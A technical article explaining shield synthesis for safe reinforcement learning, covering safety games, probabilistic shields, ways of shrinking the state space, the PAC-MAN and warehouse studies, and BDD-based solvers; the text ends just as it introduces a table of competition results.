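# Symbolic Algorithms and Tools for Shield Synthesis over Large State Spaces

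## What shield synthesis computes and why its state space grows

A shield is a component that restricts or corrects an agent's actions so that they follow a given safety rule. The agent is usually a reinforcement learning program, which improves by trying actions and collecting rewards, and it will eventually try something harmful unless something stops it. In shield synthesis, engineers compute the shield in advance from a model of the agent's surroundings and a formal statement of the rule.

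Shielding comes from hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) attached a small circuit to a large one that might be too complex to verify, so that a traffic light controller with a hidden bug, for example, could never show green to both roads at a crossing. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied shields to learning agents and described two places to put them. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-shield replaces the agent's choice if it is unsafe.

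Either way, the hard part is working out, for every situation, which actions leave the agent able to stay safe from then on. This amounts to solving a game against the environment, and each variable, agent or rule added to the model multiplies the number of positions in the game.

### From a model to a game

Reinforcement learning usually treats the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. The full MDP is often unknown and nearly always too large to analyse. Shield synthesis therefore works on an environment abstraction, a finite model that includes all safety-relevant behaviour of the environment.

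Alshiekh and colleagues formalize this with an observer function, which maps each state of the MDP to a label from a set L, and a finite automaton, which serves as the abstraction. The automaton has state set Q_M and reads one pair of label and action per step. A run counts as possible in the abstraction if it keeps the automaton inside F_M, a subset of Q_M. The only requirement is that every run of the real MDP does so, which means the abstraction may also allow runs that never occur in the MDP. The abstraction omits the MDP's probabilities and records only what could happen.

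The safety rule is also expressed as an automaton, called the specification automaton, with state set Q. It reads the same pairs and leaves its set F of safe states as soon as the run breaks the rule. This works for safety properties, which are rules whose violations can always be detected after finitely many steps. "The tank never overflows" needs almost no memory, while "once open, the valve stays open for three seconds" needs states that count the seconds.

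The product game runs both automata side by side. Its state set is

G = Q × Q_M

and in each step the environment picks a label, the agent picks an action, and both automata move on the resulting pair. The agent wins if the play stays forever within the safe set

F^g = (F × Q_M) ∪ (Q × (Q_M ∖ F_M)).

The left half of the union contains the states in which the rule still holds. The right half contains the states in which the abstraction has failed because the environment has done something impossible under the model. These states count as won by the agent, so the agent only has to cope with environments that fit the abstraction. Otherwise, the environment player could report a tank that gains fifty litres in one second, and no state would be safe against an opponent with that freedom. If a real run ever reaches a state in the right half, the model was wrong and the guarantee is void from there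 on.

The winning region W is the set of game states from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. Once W is known, the shield follows in one line. In game state g, after label l, the pre-shield allows

{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W},

where δ gives the successor state. The post-shield passes the agent's action through if its successor lies in W and otherwise substitutes some fixed action whose successor does. From a state in W there is always at least one such action, so the shield never leaves the agent without a move. It also blocks no more than it must: Alshiekh and colleagues prove that for every blocked action there is some MDP, consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, in which the action carries a non-zero probability of a later violation that no subsequent behaviour can remove. That is minimal interference relative to the abstraction.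 A coarser model makes more such MDPs possible, and the agent pays for it in lost freedom.

Their worked example is a hot water tank that holds up to 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The tank must not overflow or run dry, and after every switch the valve has to keep its new position for three seconds. The product game has 602 states, which includes one merged error state and one merged "paradise" state for all the cases in which the abstraction has failed. (The error states are the ones outside F^g. The paper's text describes them as F × Q_M, evidently a slip, since F is the set of safe states.)

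Most of the 602 states are winning. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second with no outflow adds 6 litres. A level of 93 therefore reaches 99 at worst, while 94 could reach 100. When the water runs low, the shield forces the valve open. In one state near the bottom, it blocks closing the valve because doing so could lead to failure, even though the level could also stay where it is and the tank might well remain safe.

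### A small game solved by enumeration

A smaller game shows the computation of W in full. A car follows another car at gap d, between 0 and 7, and drives at speed v, between 0 and 3. In each step the agent brakes or accelerates, which changes v by −1 or +1 to a new speed v', kept within 0 to 3. The environment then chooses e, either 0 or 1, and the gap becomes d − v' + e, kept within 0 to 7. A gap of 0 is a crash.

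There are 8 × 4 = 32 states, and 28 of them have a gap of at least 1. These 28 form the first candidate set. Each pass over the candidates keeps only the states from which the agent has an action that leads back into the set for both values of e. The set of all states with such an action is the controllable predecessor of the candidate set. The passes stop when nothing more drops out. Since a larger gap never hurts, one number per speed describes each candidate set:

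| | Smallest gap at v = 0 | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 3 | States left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 28 |
| Pass 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 25 |
| Pass 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 24 |
| Pass 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 24 |

Pass 1 removes (d=1, v=2), (d=1, v=3) and (d=2, v=3), because even braking in these states can lead to a crash in the next step. At (d=2, v=3), for instance, braking gives v' = 2, and with e = 0 the gap closes to 0. Pass 2 removes (d=3, v=3), because braking there leads at worst to (d=1, v=2), which is not a crash but was removed in pass 1. Pass 3 removes nothing, so the winning region consists of the 24 remaining states, which have d ≥ 1 for v ≤ 1, d ≥ 2 for v = 2, and d ≥ 4 for v = 3.

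If the car accelerates at (d=3, v=1), its speed becomes 2 and the gap shrinks to 1 or 2. This does not cause an immediate crash, but the shield blocks it because e = 0 leads to (d=1, v=2), where braking only reduces the speed to 1 and the gap may still fall to 0. At (d=4, v=1), accelerating leads at worst to (d=2, v=2), which is in the winning region, so the shield allows it. Checking all 24 states this way gives the complete pre-shield, which always allows braking. It allows accelerating only with a gap of at least 2 at speed 0, at least 4 at speed 1, and the full 7 at speeds 2 and 3.

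The order of moves differs between papers. In the car game, as in the survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), the agent moves first, so a state survives a pass only if one action suits every reply from the environment. In the game of Alshiekh and colleagues the environment moves first, so a state survives if there is a suitable action for each label, even if no single action suits every label. The car game has the same winning region under both orders because braking is the best answer to either value of e. The permitted actions differ, however, since an agent that knew e = 1 before acting could safely accelerate at (d=3, v=1). In other games the winning region can change too.

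### Linear in the graph, exponential in the variables

An explicit-state solver, which stores and processes each state individually, needs little computation for this problem relative to the size of its input. Könighofer and colleagues describe the usual method as a backward traversal. It starts from the unsafe states and repeatedly adds states from which the environment can move into the set collected so far, whatever the agent does. In the car game this lost set grows from 4 states to 7 to 8, the mirror image of the table. A careful implementation avoids rescanning every state on each pass by keeping a count, for each state, of the actions that still look safe. It lowers the count when a successor turns out to be lost, so it handles each edge of the game graph only once. The running time is then O(|V| + |E|) for a graph with |V| states and |E| edges, the bound that *Automata-based Quantitative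 Verification* (2020) gives for safety games. The car game has 32 × 2 × 2 = 128 edges.

People describe a game using variables, and the size of its graph is exponential in the number of variables. Synthesis competitions, for example, describe a game as a circuit. In the format of *The First Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2014)* (2015), the states are all possible contents of the circuit's latches. Each latch holds one bit, so n latches give 2^n states. Even a small circuit with forty latches has about 1.1 trillion states.

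The number of possible moves also grows exponentially with the number of input and output bits. *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017) includes an explicit method that turns the game into a Horn formula, a restricted kind of Boolean formula that a solver can decide in linear time. The formula needs a variable for each state, each pair of state and input, and each triple of state, input and output. With ten input bits and ten output bits, one state alone contributes more than a million variables, so even a linear-time solver can still be slow.

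The car game grows in the same way. If the agent tracks k vehicles ahead instead of one, each with its own gap and e, the game has 4 · 8^k states and 8 · 16^k edges. Ten vehicles give about 4.3 billion states and 8.8 trillion edges, though the game's description would still fit on a page.

Rules also multiply the state count, because each has its own automaton. Bloem and colleagues form the product of all the property automata, whose size is the product of the individual sizes, so ten rules with four states each can produce 4^10, or about a million, combinations before the environment's states are counted. The car's rule is a plain condition on the current state and adds only an error state. A rule against accelerating twice in a row would add one bit of memory and double the game to 64 states. The original shield by Bloem and colleagues adds a second exponential increase, because after the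 circuit makes a mistake, the shield tracks every state the circuit might have been intended to be in. This requires sets of automaton states, up to 2^|R| of them for a product automaton with |R| states. The construction for learning agents omits this step.

Other agents are the third source of growth. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) models an agent and m adversaries that move in turn on a graph with node set V. A state records all their positions and whose turn it is, so there are |V|^(m+1) · (m+1) states. A graph with 100 nodes gives 20,000 states with one adversary and 50 billion with four. The full model also has tokens on the edges, which determine the agent's rewards and would double the number of states for each edge. No safety rule refers to the tokens, so the shield computation can leave them out.

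### When some risk is acceptable

The game treats every possible event as if it were bound to happen. If a sensor fails once in a million readings, or wind occasionally pushes a drone sideways, the winning region may be empty. Probabilistic shields keep the probabilities of the MDP and rate safety with a number instead of a yes or no.

The risk of an action is the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within the horizon that remains achievable after taking the action, where the horizon h is the number of future steps over which safety counts. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

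risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a)(s') · p_min(s', h − 1),

with the sum over all successors s'. P(s, a)(s') is the probability of moving to s', and p_min is the minimum, over all ways of behaving afterwards, of the probability of reaching an unsafe state in the steps that remain. The pre-shield allows every action whose risk is at most a threshold and blocks the rest. If no action in a state meets the threshold, the shield falls back to the actions with the least risk. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the same test in terms of the probability of staying safe, and its fallback is a little more generous: it admits all actions within a fixed margin of the safest one.

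Suppose that e = 0 has probability 0.1 in the car game. Accelerating at (d=3, v=1) then leads to (d=1, v=2) with probability 0.1. From there, the agent's safest action is to brake, which still leads to a crash with probability 0.1. The other successor is in the winning region and carries no risk. The risk of accelerating is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for any horizon of two or more steps, and zero for a horizon of one, because the crash happens on the second step. A threshold of 0.05 allows the action. A threshold of 0 with an unlimited horizon produces the same shield as the game.

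Jansen and colleagues use a relative threshold instead of an absolute one. Their probabilistic shield allows an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the risk of the safest available action, where δ is a parameter between 0 and 1. The shield allows only the safest actions at δ = 1 and every action at δ = 0. In the car example, braking at (d=3, v=1) has risk 0, so this rule blocks accelerating for every δ above 0, however small its risk. Readers therefore need to know which rule a reported threshold belongs to before they can interpret it.

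Finite horizons are common here because an event with a small but constant chance per step happens with probability one given unlimited time, so a shield over an infinite horizon would be nearly as strict as the game. Könighofer and colleagues suggest using the mission time or the expected battery life as the horizon.

The total risk of a run can exceed the threshold. In a four-step example from the same survey, a risky action fails with probability 0.1 each time and a safe alternative is always available. A shield with threshold 0.1 allows the risky action at every step, since the agent could always act safely afterwards. An agent that takes it four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9^4, about 34%. This cannot happen in the absolute game, where keeping each step inside the winning region keeps the whole run safe.

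*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) shows that this has no simple fix. In its counterexample, chance leads to one of two states, each of which offers an action that ends in disaster. A policy that takes the bad action in only one state keeps the total probability of disaster at the permitted 0.5, while a policy that takes it in both makes disaster certain. A shield acts only on the path the current run has taken, so it must either block a policy that is within the limit or allow one that exceeds it. No shield can therefore both guarantee the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged.

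The number of states is as much of an obstacle when shields use probabilities, and the horizon becomes an extra factor. A dynamic program computes the minimum probabilities, and Könighofer and colleagues give its running time as linear in the number of states, actions and steps of the horizon. In June 2026, Tempest, the shield synthesis tool that Pranger and Könighofer maintain, still ran all its shield queries on explicit-state models, which they give as the reason it suits only small state spaces.

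## Estimating the size of the game and shrinking the model

An engineer can estimate the size of a game before running a solver by multiplying together the number of values each variable can take, the number of positions each moving agent can occupy and the number of states in the specification automaton. Four agents on a 10 × 10 grid have 100^4 = 10^8 joint positions, and a rule whose automaton has five states raises the total to 5 × 10^8. A battery gauge with 100 levels would raise it to 5 × 10^10.

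Memory depends even more on the number of transitions. Suppose each of the four agents can stay put or step to one of four neighbouring cells, and that one is the learning agent while the other three move at random. If all four agents move at once, the learning agent has 5 actions with up to 5^3 = 125 outcomes each, so a state has up to 625 transitions. If they take turns, the model has to record whose turn it is, which quadruples the number of states, but each state has at most five transitions.

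| | Assumed size | All move at once | Moving in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | | 5 × 10^8 | 2 × 10^9 |
| Transitions | | 3.1 × 10^11 | 10^10 |
| One set of states | 1 bit per state | 63 MB | 250 MB |
| One number per state | 8 bytes per state | 4 GB | 16 GB |
| Transition matrix | 16 bytes per transition | 5 TB | 160 GB |

In the last three rows, sets are stored as bit vectors, values as arrays of floating-point numbers and transitions as sparse matrices. These are the explicit storage forms in the lecture slides on PRISM, a probabilistic model checker (a program that computes the probabilities of events in models such as MDPs). A sparse matrix leaves out the zeros, so its memory use is roughly proportional to the number of possible transitions, as *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) explains for Storm, the model checker on which Tempest is built. Of the 16 bytes, 8 are for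 the probability, which is the size *Splitter Orderings for Probabilistic Bisimulation* (2023) gives for both PRISM and Storm, and an assumed 8 are for the index of the successor state.

In either version, a workstation with 64 GB of memory could hold the values but not the matrix. Building the model in a compressed form doesn't help if the solver unpacks it later. According to Storm's documentation, its hybrid engine, which does this, needs the sparse matrix to fit into memory.

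As in the car game, the order of moves can affect which actions are safe. Moving in turn also makes each round take four steps, so a horizon of ten rounds becomes forty steps.

A solver can use far less memory on a game without probabilities, because it can compute each state's successors from the rules as needed and store only one bit per state. Recomputing the successors is slower, however, and a single pass over 3.1 × 10^11 transitions takes about 52 minutes at 100 million transitions per second.

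### Leaving variables out

Most models contain variables that have nothing to do with safety. Könighofer and colleagues give the temperature and the destination as examples for a delivery drone that must not hit buildings. The shield must still work with the agent's full observations, so Pranger and Könighofer have the user supply a translation function that maps each observation to a state of the smaller model.

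Leaving out a variable keeps the winning region and every risk exactly the same if the safety rule does not mention the variable and the variable does not influence how the remaining variables change or which actions are available. To check this, the modeller lists the variables in the rule, adds every variable that influences one already on the list, and repeats this until the list stops growing. Any variable not on the final list can be left out.

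Skipping the check can make the shield unsafe, as the car game shows. Suppose the road may be icy, and braking on ice leaves the speed unchanged. Without a variable for ice, the solver correctly finds the same 24 winning states as before, but its guarantee holds only on a dry road. The shield allows accelerating at (d=4, v=1), which can lead to (d=2, v=2). Braking on ice then keeps the speed at 2, and with e = 0 the car crashes.

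The modeller can repair this by keeping the variable, which doubles the game to 64 states. If the road stays the same throughout a run, 31 of them are winning. Of these, 24 are on a dry road, and the other 7 are on ice with the car standing still and a gap of at least 1. The modeller can also leave the variable out and let the environment decide in every step whether the brakes work. The game then keeps its 32 states and the shield is safe on any road, but only the 7 standing states with a gap of at least 1 are winning, so the shield never lets the car move off.

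Counters for time or energy often enlarge the model more than any other variable. Modellers usually store the amount used so far in the state, so the model grows with the limit. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* describes an alternative in which the model labels states or actions with the amount they use, and Storm answers the query by repeatedly analysing the much smaller model without the counter. The shield still needs to know the remaining budget at runtime, since an action that is safe with a full battery may be unsafe with a nearly empty one.

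### Merging and removing states

A violation is permanent, so the modeller can merge all error states into one that leads only to itself. If one of the five automaton states in the grid example is the error state, this reduces 5 × 10^8 states to 4 × 10^8 + 1. The winning region and the risks stay the same. But the merged state no longer records where the agent was when the violation occurred, so the shield cannot recommend actions to an agent that needs to recover.

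Multiplying the sizes of the variables' ranges gives the number of potential states, but a run may be able to reach far fewer. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) models a children's game in which the players throw a die and pick fruit from four trees, with four pieces on each, before a raven has walked five steps to the orchard. The trees allow 5^4 combinations, the raven has 6 positions and the die has 7 values, including "not thrown yet", which makes 26,250 potential states. The tutorial's model has 22,469 states and 44,954 transitions. In nearly all the missing combinations, the game is over but a throw has yet to be played. At 16 bytes per transition, the matrix takes up 0.7 MB.

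No general formula gives the number of reachable states, so tools explore the model from its initial state, following every action until they find no new states. With an unbounded counter, this exploration would never end, so Stormvogel, the Python library in the tutorial, has an adjustable limit on the number of states. Volk and colleagues begin with a version of the game that has two trees, two pieces of fruit on each and a raven two steps away. This version has 90 states, few enough to check the model by eye.

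Small changes to the rules can greatly change the number of reachable positions. If all four agents on the grid move at once and none may stand still, every agent alternates between black and white cells, as on a chessboard. Two agents that start on the same colour will always be on the same colour, and at most one eighth of the 10^8 joint positions are reachable. If agents may stand still, all 10^8 positions are reachable.

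Removing unreachable states does not affect runs that begin in a chosen initial state. But a robot switched on in a different place may be in a state for which the shield has no entry.

Some reachable states can still behave identically. Two states are bisimilar if the safety rule treats them alike and every action in one has a counterpart in the other that leads to each group of bisimilar states with the same total probability. To find these groups, an algorithm first separates safe from unsafe states. It then repeatedly splits any group whose members differ in their probabilities of moving into some other group, until no group needs splitting. Merging each group into one state preserves the probability of reaching an unsafe state, both eventually and within any given number of steps.

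In the orchard game, Volk and colleagues remove 95% of the states this way. Much of the reduction comes from symmetry. Winning depends only on how many pieces are left on each tree, not on which fruit the tree bears, so the 625 combinations become 70. On the grid, three adversaries that behave alike have 171,700 distinguishable arrangements instead of a million.

Mirror symmetry is trickier for shields, because "left" in one state corresponds to "right" in its mirror image. The merged model has the correct risks, but a shield that used the merged model's action names could block the wrong move. One solution is to compute p_min on the merged model and then apply the risk formula to the original state's own transitions. Another is to merge only states whose action names also match, as the verification tool mCRL2 does, according to *Splitter Orderings for Probabilistic Bisimulation*.

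*The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* points out that most bisimulation algorithms need the complete model before they can start merging states. They therefore fail on a model that doesn't fit into memory, even if the reduced model would be tiny. They also preserve a whole class of properties, when a shield may need only one. Storm's game-based abstraction merges states more aggressively and works directly from the model's description. It computes lower and upper bounds on the probabilities and refines the abstraction until the bounds are close enough. For a shield, an upper bound on the risk is enough to be safe, though a loose bound blocks harmless actions.

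Limiting the horizon to h steps preserves the exact risk over those steps and ignores everything later. This reduces the number of states only if the solver treats each starting state separately, because a computation that covers all states at once still includes every state. In three rounds an agent on the grid can reach at most 25 cells, so four agents starting from one joint position can reach at most 25^4 = 390,625 joint positions instead of 10^8. However, the solver has to repeat the work for every starting state, and with a three-round horizon an agent can still enter a dead end that takes four rounds to become fatal.

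### PAC-MAN and the warehouse

Jansen and colleagues tried several of these reductions on the arcade game PAC-MAN, in which an avatar collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. The final version of the study is *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020).

To estimate the probabilities of the ghosts' moves, they first watched each ghost in small mazes and counted how often it took each passage while the avatar was in a certain zone, such as near or far, north or south. They then divided these counts by the totals. Because the zones are relative to the ghost, the same behaviour model also works in larger mazes.

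The full model of the classic maze has roughly 10^50 states because it has to record which dots are left. Removing the dots leaves about 10^12 states. The difference is a factor of 10^38, about what 126 dots would contribute if each is either present or eaten. The reduction is exact because the modelled ghosts behave the same way whichever dots are left. If eating a special dot made the ghosts harmless, the model would have to track that dot.

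Storing one 8-byte number for each of 10^12 states would take 8 TB, and the computer had 16 GB of memory, so Jansen and colleagues never built the whole model. They computed the shield separately for each state in which the avatar has to decide, using only the positions reachable within a horizon of 10 steps. They also dealt with one ghost at a time and left out ghosts too far away to reach the avatar within the horizon. This produced many models of roughly 10^6 states, which Storm could check one after another or in parallel.

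The researchers combined the results by treating collisions with different ghosts as independent events. If an action has risk p₁ from one ghost and p₂ from another, its total risk is p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂, provided that the same evasive moves work against both. The shield then applied the relative threshold δ, which they lowered temporarily whenever the avatar stopped making progress.

The agent learned for 300 episodes with and without the shield. It gained 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 point per step and 500 when a ghost caught it.

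| Maze, ghosts | Model-checking calls | Time (s) | Score without / with shield | Win rate without / with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, 1 | 5,912 | 584 | −359.6 / 535.3 | 0.04 / 0.84 |
| 17 × 6, 2 | 5,841 | 1,072 | −195.6 / 253.9 | 0.04 / 0.40 |
| 17 × 10, 3 | 51,732 | 3,681 | −220.8 / −40.5 | 0.01 / 0.07 |
| 27 × 25, 4 | 269,426 | 19,941 | −129.3 / 339.9 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

The times are for a single processor core, and four cores could in principle cut the longest from five and a half hours to less than an hour and a half. The calls for that maze averaged 0.07 seconds each. At a million states per call, a single core would have had to process more than 13 million states per second, so 10^6 is probably the size of the larger models, not the typical one. Könighofer and colleagues cite this study as evidence that shielding can handle environments with billions of states. The environment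 did have that many states, but each call handled a much smaller model.

The shield raised the average score in every maze, but it gave much weaker protection than the word "shield" might suggest. An episode ends only when the avatar collects every dot or a ghost catches it, so a win rate of 0.84 means the single ghost caught the shielded avatar in about 16% of episodes. In the largest maze the ghosts caught it almost every time, and its score rose only because it survived longer and ate more dots first. Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, a ten-step horizon is too short to keep the avatar from being surrounded. Checking the ghosts one at a time may also have contributed, because an avatar in a corridor can run from either of two ghosts but not from both.

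In the second case study, a fork-lift truck collects packages from warehouse shelves and takes them to an exit while other trucks do the same. Some corridors may be too narrow for two trucks to pass. Jansen and colleagues saved work by computing the shield only for the crossings closest to the exit, where traffic is heaviest. Without a shield, the average score was −186 and the win rate was 0.16. Shielding two crossings raised them to −27.6 and 0.31, four crossings to 303 and 0.59, and eight to 420 and 0.71. Shielding more than eight made very little further difference.

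This shortcut preserves the risk calculation at the shielded crossings but offers no protection elsewhere. Even at those crossings, the calculated risk assumes that the truck will drive as safely as possible afterwards, but nothing makes it do so once it leaves the shielded area.

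## Solving the game with binary decision diagrams

Jansen and colleagues handled a maze with 10^12 states without building most of it. A solver can also keep the whole game and store sets of states in a compressed form instead of listing them one by one. The compressed form is usually a binary decision diagram (BDD), a graph that represents a Boolean function and can therefore represent any set of states encoded as bit strings. Solvers that compute with whole sets of states are called symbolic.

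### How a diagram represents a set

In the car game, two bits, v₁ and v₀, can encode the speed, and three bits, d₂, d₁ and d₀, can encode the gap. The winning region is then a Boolean function of these five bits that equals 1 for the 24 winning states and 0 for the other 8.

A decision tree for this function tests the bits in a fixed order. It has 31 internal nodes, each with one branch for 0 and one for 1, and 32 leaves. Two rules turn the tree into a BDD. One merges identical parts of the graph, including leaves, and the other deletes any node whose two branches lead to the same node.

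With the order v₁, v₀, d₂, d₁, d₀, eight internal nodes remain. The root tests v₁. If v₁ is 0, the speed is 0 or 1 and the gap must be at least 1 in both cases, so the diagram skips v₀ and uses three nodes to check whether any gap bit is 1. If v₁ is 1, a node for v₀ separates speed 2 from speed 3. Speed 2 requires a gap of at least 2, which takes two nodes (d₂, then d₁), and speed 3 requires a gap of at least 4, which takes one (d₂).

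Every set has exactly one reduced diagram for a given order of the bits, and BDD libraries store each diagram only once. A solver can therefore tell whether two sets are equal in a single step, however large they are.

The libraries start from diagrams for single bits and combine them, so they never build the full tree. To form the union of two sets f and g, the library takes the first bit x that either diagram tests and splits each set into the part with x = 0 (f₀ and g₀) and the part with x = 1 (f₁ and g₁). It computes f₀ ∨ g₀ and f₁ ∨ g₁ in the same way and joins the results with a node for x. Because it stores the result for each pair it has combined, the work is at most proportional to the product of the two diagrams' sizes. Intersection works the same way with ∧ in place of ∨, and taking the complement swaps the two leaves.

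Quantifiers reduce to these operations:

∃x f = f₀ ∨ f₁  and  ∀x f = f₀ ∧ f₁.

Quantifying both speed bits of the winning region with ∃ gives the gaps that are winning at some speed (d ≥ 1), and quantifying them with ∀ gives the gaps that are winning at every speed (d ≥ 4). Quantifying each bit combines two diagrams, so it can square the size in the worst case. Quantification is often the most computationally demanding part of solving a game.

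### One pass over all states at once

Two more bits describe the moves in the car game. The action bit a is 1 for accelerating and 0 for braking, and the environment's choice e is already a bit. Each state bit has a next-state function that gives its value after the step. For the speed bits, the new v₁ is 1 if at least two of a, v₁ and v₀ are 1, and the new v₀ is 1 if at least two of a, v₁ and ¬v₀ are 1.

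Let δ(s, a, e) be the successor of state s. The controllable predecessor of a set W depends on who moves first:

agent first: CPre(W)(s) = ∃a ∀e W(δ(s, a, e))

environment first: CPre(W)(s) = ∀e ∃a W(δ(s, a, e)).

The solver starts with W := F, the set of safe states, and repeats

W := F ∧ CPre(W)

until W stops changing. In the first pass over the car game, ∀e leaves the condition that the gap exceeds the new speed, because e = 0 is the worst case. ∃a then picks braking, the action with the lowest new speed. The result is the set with minimum gaps 1, 1, 2 and 3, which took a check of every state in the explicit solution.

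Although W only shrinks from pass to pass, its diagram grows from three nodes to nine and then falls to eight. Intermediate peaks can be much higher in large games, so a solver may run out of memory before reaching a winning region whose diagram would have fit easily.

A pre-shield needs one more operation. If the agent moves first, the allowed actions are

Allowed(s, a) = W(s) ∧ ∀e W(δ(s, a, e)).

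If the environment moves first, the relation keeps e as an argument instead of quantifying over it. In the car game, when the agent moves first, the relation contains 36 state-action pairs. Its diagram has 12 nodes when a is the first bit.

A post-shield also needs one specific replacement for each unsafe action. *The First Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2014)* describes a common way to choose it. The solver goes through the action bits in turn, setting each to 0 wherever the relation permits and to 1 elsewhere. In the car game, the resulting replacement is always braking.

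In the competition's circuit format, the environment moves first. To get the opposite order, an engineer can add a latch for each action bit, so that an action takes effect one step later, together with an input the agent has not yet seen. Solvers for this format also tend to work backwards from the unsafe states, which swaps the universal and existential quantifiers in the formula.

### How the variable order and links between cars affect size

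Suppose ten cars drive on ten separate roads, each behind its own vehicle. The game has 50 state bits, and its winning region contains 24^10 states, or about 6.3 × 10^13. If the variable order keeps each car's bits together, the diagram is a chain of ten copies of the eight-node diagram. Each edge that would lead to the leaf 1 in one copy leads to the root of the next copy instead.

The resulting 80 nodes take up 1.3 kB at 16 bytes per node, while a bit vector for all 2^50 potential states would take up 141 TB. But the number of states is a poor measure of difficulty here, since solving ten separate games of 32 states each would give the same answer.

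The saving disappears if the order puts all the speeds before all the gaps. Once the diagram has tested the speeds, each car has one of three minimum gaps, and each of the 3^10 = 59,049 combinations needs its own node. The diagram has 4 · (3^10 − 1) = 236,192 nodes in total, and every additional car roughly triples this number.

A rule that links the cars can enlarge the diagram even more. Suppose cars 1 and 6 follow the same wide lorry in adjacent lanes and must stay side by side at the same speed, and the same holds for cars 2 and 7, and so on. This leaves only 24^5 winning states, about 8 million. But with the bits in the order car 1 to car 10, the diagram needs a separate node for every combination of states of the first five cars, because each combination permits different states for the last five. The diagram has more nodes than the set has states, and a plain list of the states would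 take less memory. Alternating the bits of the two cars in each pair reduces the diagram to 25 nodes per pair.

| Cars | Order of the bits | Winning states | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Speed, then gap | 24 | 8 |
| One | Gap, then speed | 24 | 6 |
| Ten, independent | Car by car | 6.3 × 10^13 | 80 |
| Ten, independent | All speeds, then all gaps | 6.3 × 10^13 | 236,192 |
| Five linked pairs | Car by car | 8.0 × 10^6 | More than 8 million |
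| Five linked pairs | Partners' bits alternating | 8.0 × 10^6 | 125 |

Some constraints that link variables need only small diagrams. If the rule caps the sum of the ten speeds, the diagram only has to distinguish the possible running totals after each car, and a few thousand nodes are enough. Other functions need large diagrams under every variable order. The standard example is multiplication, where the middle bits of the product of two n-bit numbers need a number of nodes exponential in n. BDDs are therefore a poor choice for a model that multiplies speed by time, unless the numbers are short.

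### What to change when the solver runs out of memory

BDD solvers often run out of memory, and when they do so helps to identify the cause. If it happens before the first pass, the transition relation is the likely cause. This single diagram represents every possible step and needs two copies of each state bit, one for before the step and one for after. A partitioned transition relation replaces it with a list of smaller diagrams, usually one per state bit, whose intersection is the full relation.

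The solver can often do without the transition relation. To find the states whose successor lies in W, it takes the diagram of W and replaces each state bit with that bit's next-state function, so it doesn't need a second copy of the state bits. *Quick notes on submitted tools for SYNTCOMP* (2016) describes this method for the solver SDF. SDF also keeps the diagrams it has computed for the circuit's gates, which helped on one group of benchmarks. The competition's reports call the substitution a "partitioned transition relation" and use "direct substitution" only for latches that merely copy another bit, which can confuse readers of the tool descriptions.

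Partitioning does not always help. Basil, a solver by Rüdiger Ehlers, was the only BDD tool in the 2014 competition that built the full relation, and also the only tool to solve four of the factory assembly benchmarks. In these, two robot arms must finish their tasks on objects passing on a conveyor belt.

Memory may also peak in the middle of a pass, even when the sets before and after it are small. The solver is then probably intersecting large diagrams and quantifying only afterwards. Early quantification removes each bit as soon as no remaining part of the relation depends on it. In the ten-car game, the new speed and gap of car 3 appear only in the parts for car 3. The solver can intersect W with those parts, remove car 3's new bits and move on to the next car, so it never has to hold a diagram with the old and new bits of all ten cars.

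Some libraries can intersect and quantify in one operation, without building the intersection first. Simple BDD Solver, by Leonid Ryzhyk and Adam Walker, moves the safety condition outside the innermost quantifier to use this operation. AbsSynthe, from the Université Libre de Bruxelles, reduces the work of a pass by simplifying the next-state functions, which need to be correct only for states not yet known to be lost.

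When even easily described sets have enormous diagrams, the variable order is probably bad. Most libraries can reorder the variables during the computation. The usual method, sifting, moves one variable through every position, leaves it where the diagrams are smallest and continues with the next. All four BDD tools in the 2014 competition did this automatically, and the organisers write that algorithms without it are usually not competitive. However, it accounts for much of the solvers' running time. A solver should also release diagrams as soon as it no longer needs them, because the library otherwise counts them when it searches for a better order.

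The diagrams may still be too large because many of the model's bits matter only in a few situations. Abstraction refinement starts with a small set of conditions, such as a subset of the state bits, and treats all states that agree on them as one. It then solves the game twice, once with a stronger environment than the real one and once with a weaker one. A win for the agent against the stronger environment also holds in the real game, as does a loss against the weaker one. If neither happens, the solver adds conditions and tries again.

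A solver that uses this method and stops at the first proof that the agent can win has found only part of the winning region. A shield built from that part is safe but blocks some harmless actions, so the engineer has to decide whether allowing them is worth further refinement.

AbsSynthe implements this kind of abstraction, but its developers found in 2014 that their abstract algorithms performed worse overall than the ordinary one. Abstraction did slightly better in the 2018 competition, where two versions of Simple BDD Solver that used it solved 165 and 159 problems, compared with 161 for the version without it.

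### Results in the synthesis competition

The safety track of SYNTCOMP provides the broadest comparison of these solvers. Its main task is to decide whether the controller of a given circuit can keep the error output at 0 forever. *The 5th Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2018)* (Jacobs, Bloem and colleagues, 2019) reports the 2018 results. The table shows how many problems the best version of each BDD tool solved on a single processor core in 2014 and 2018.

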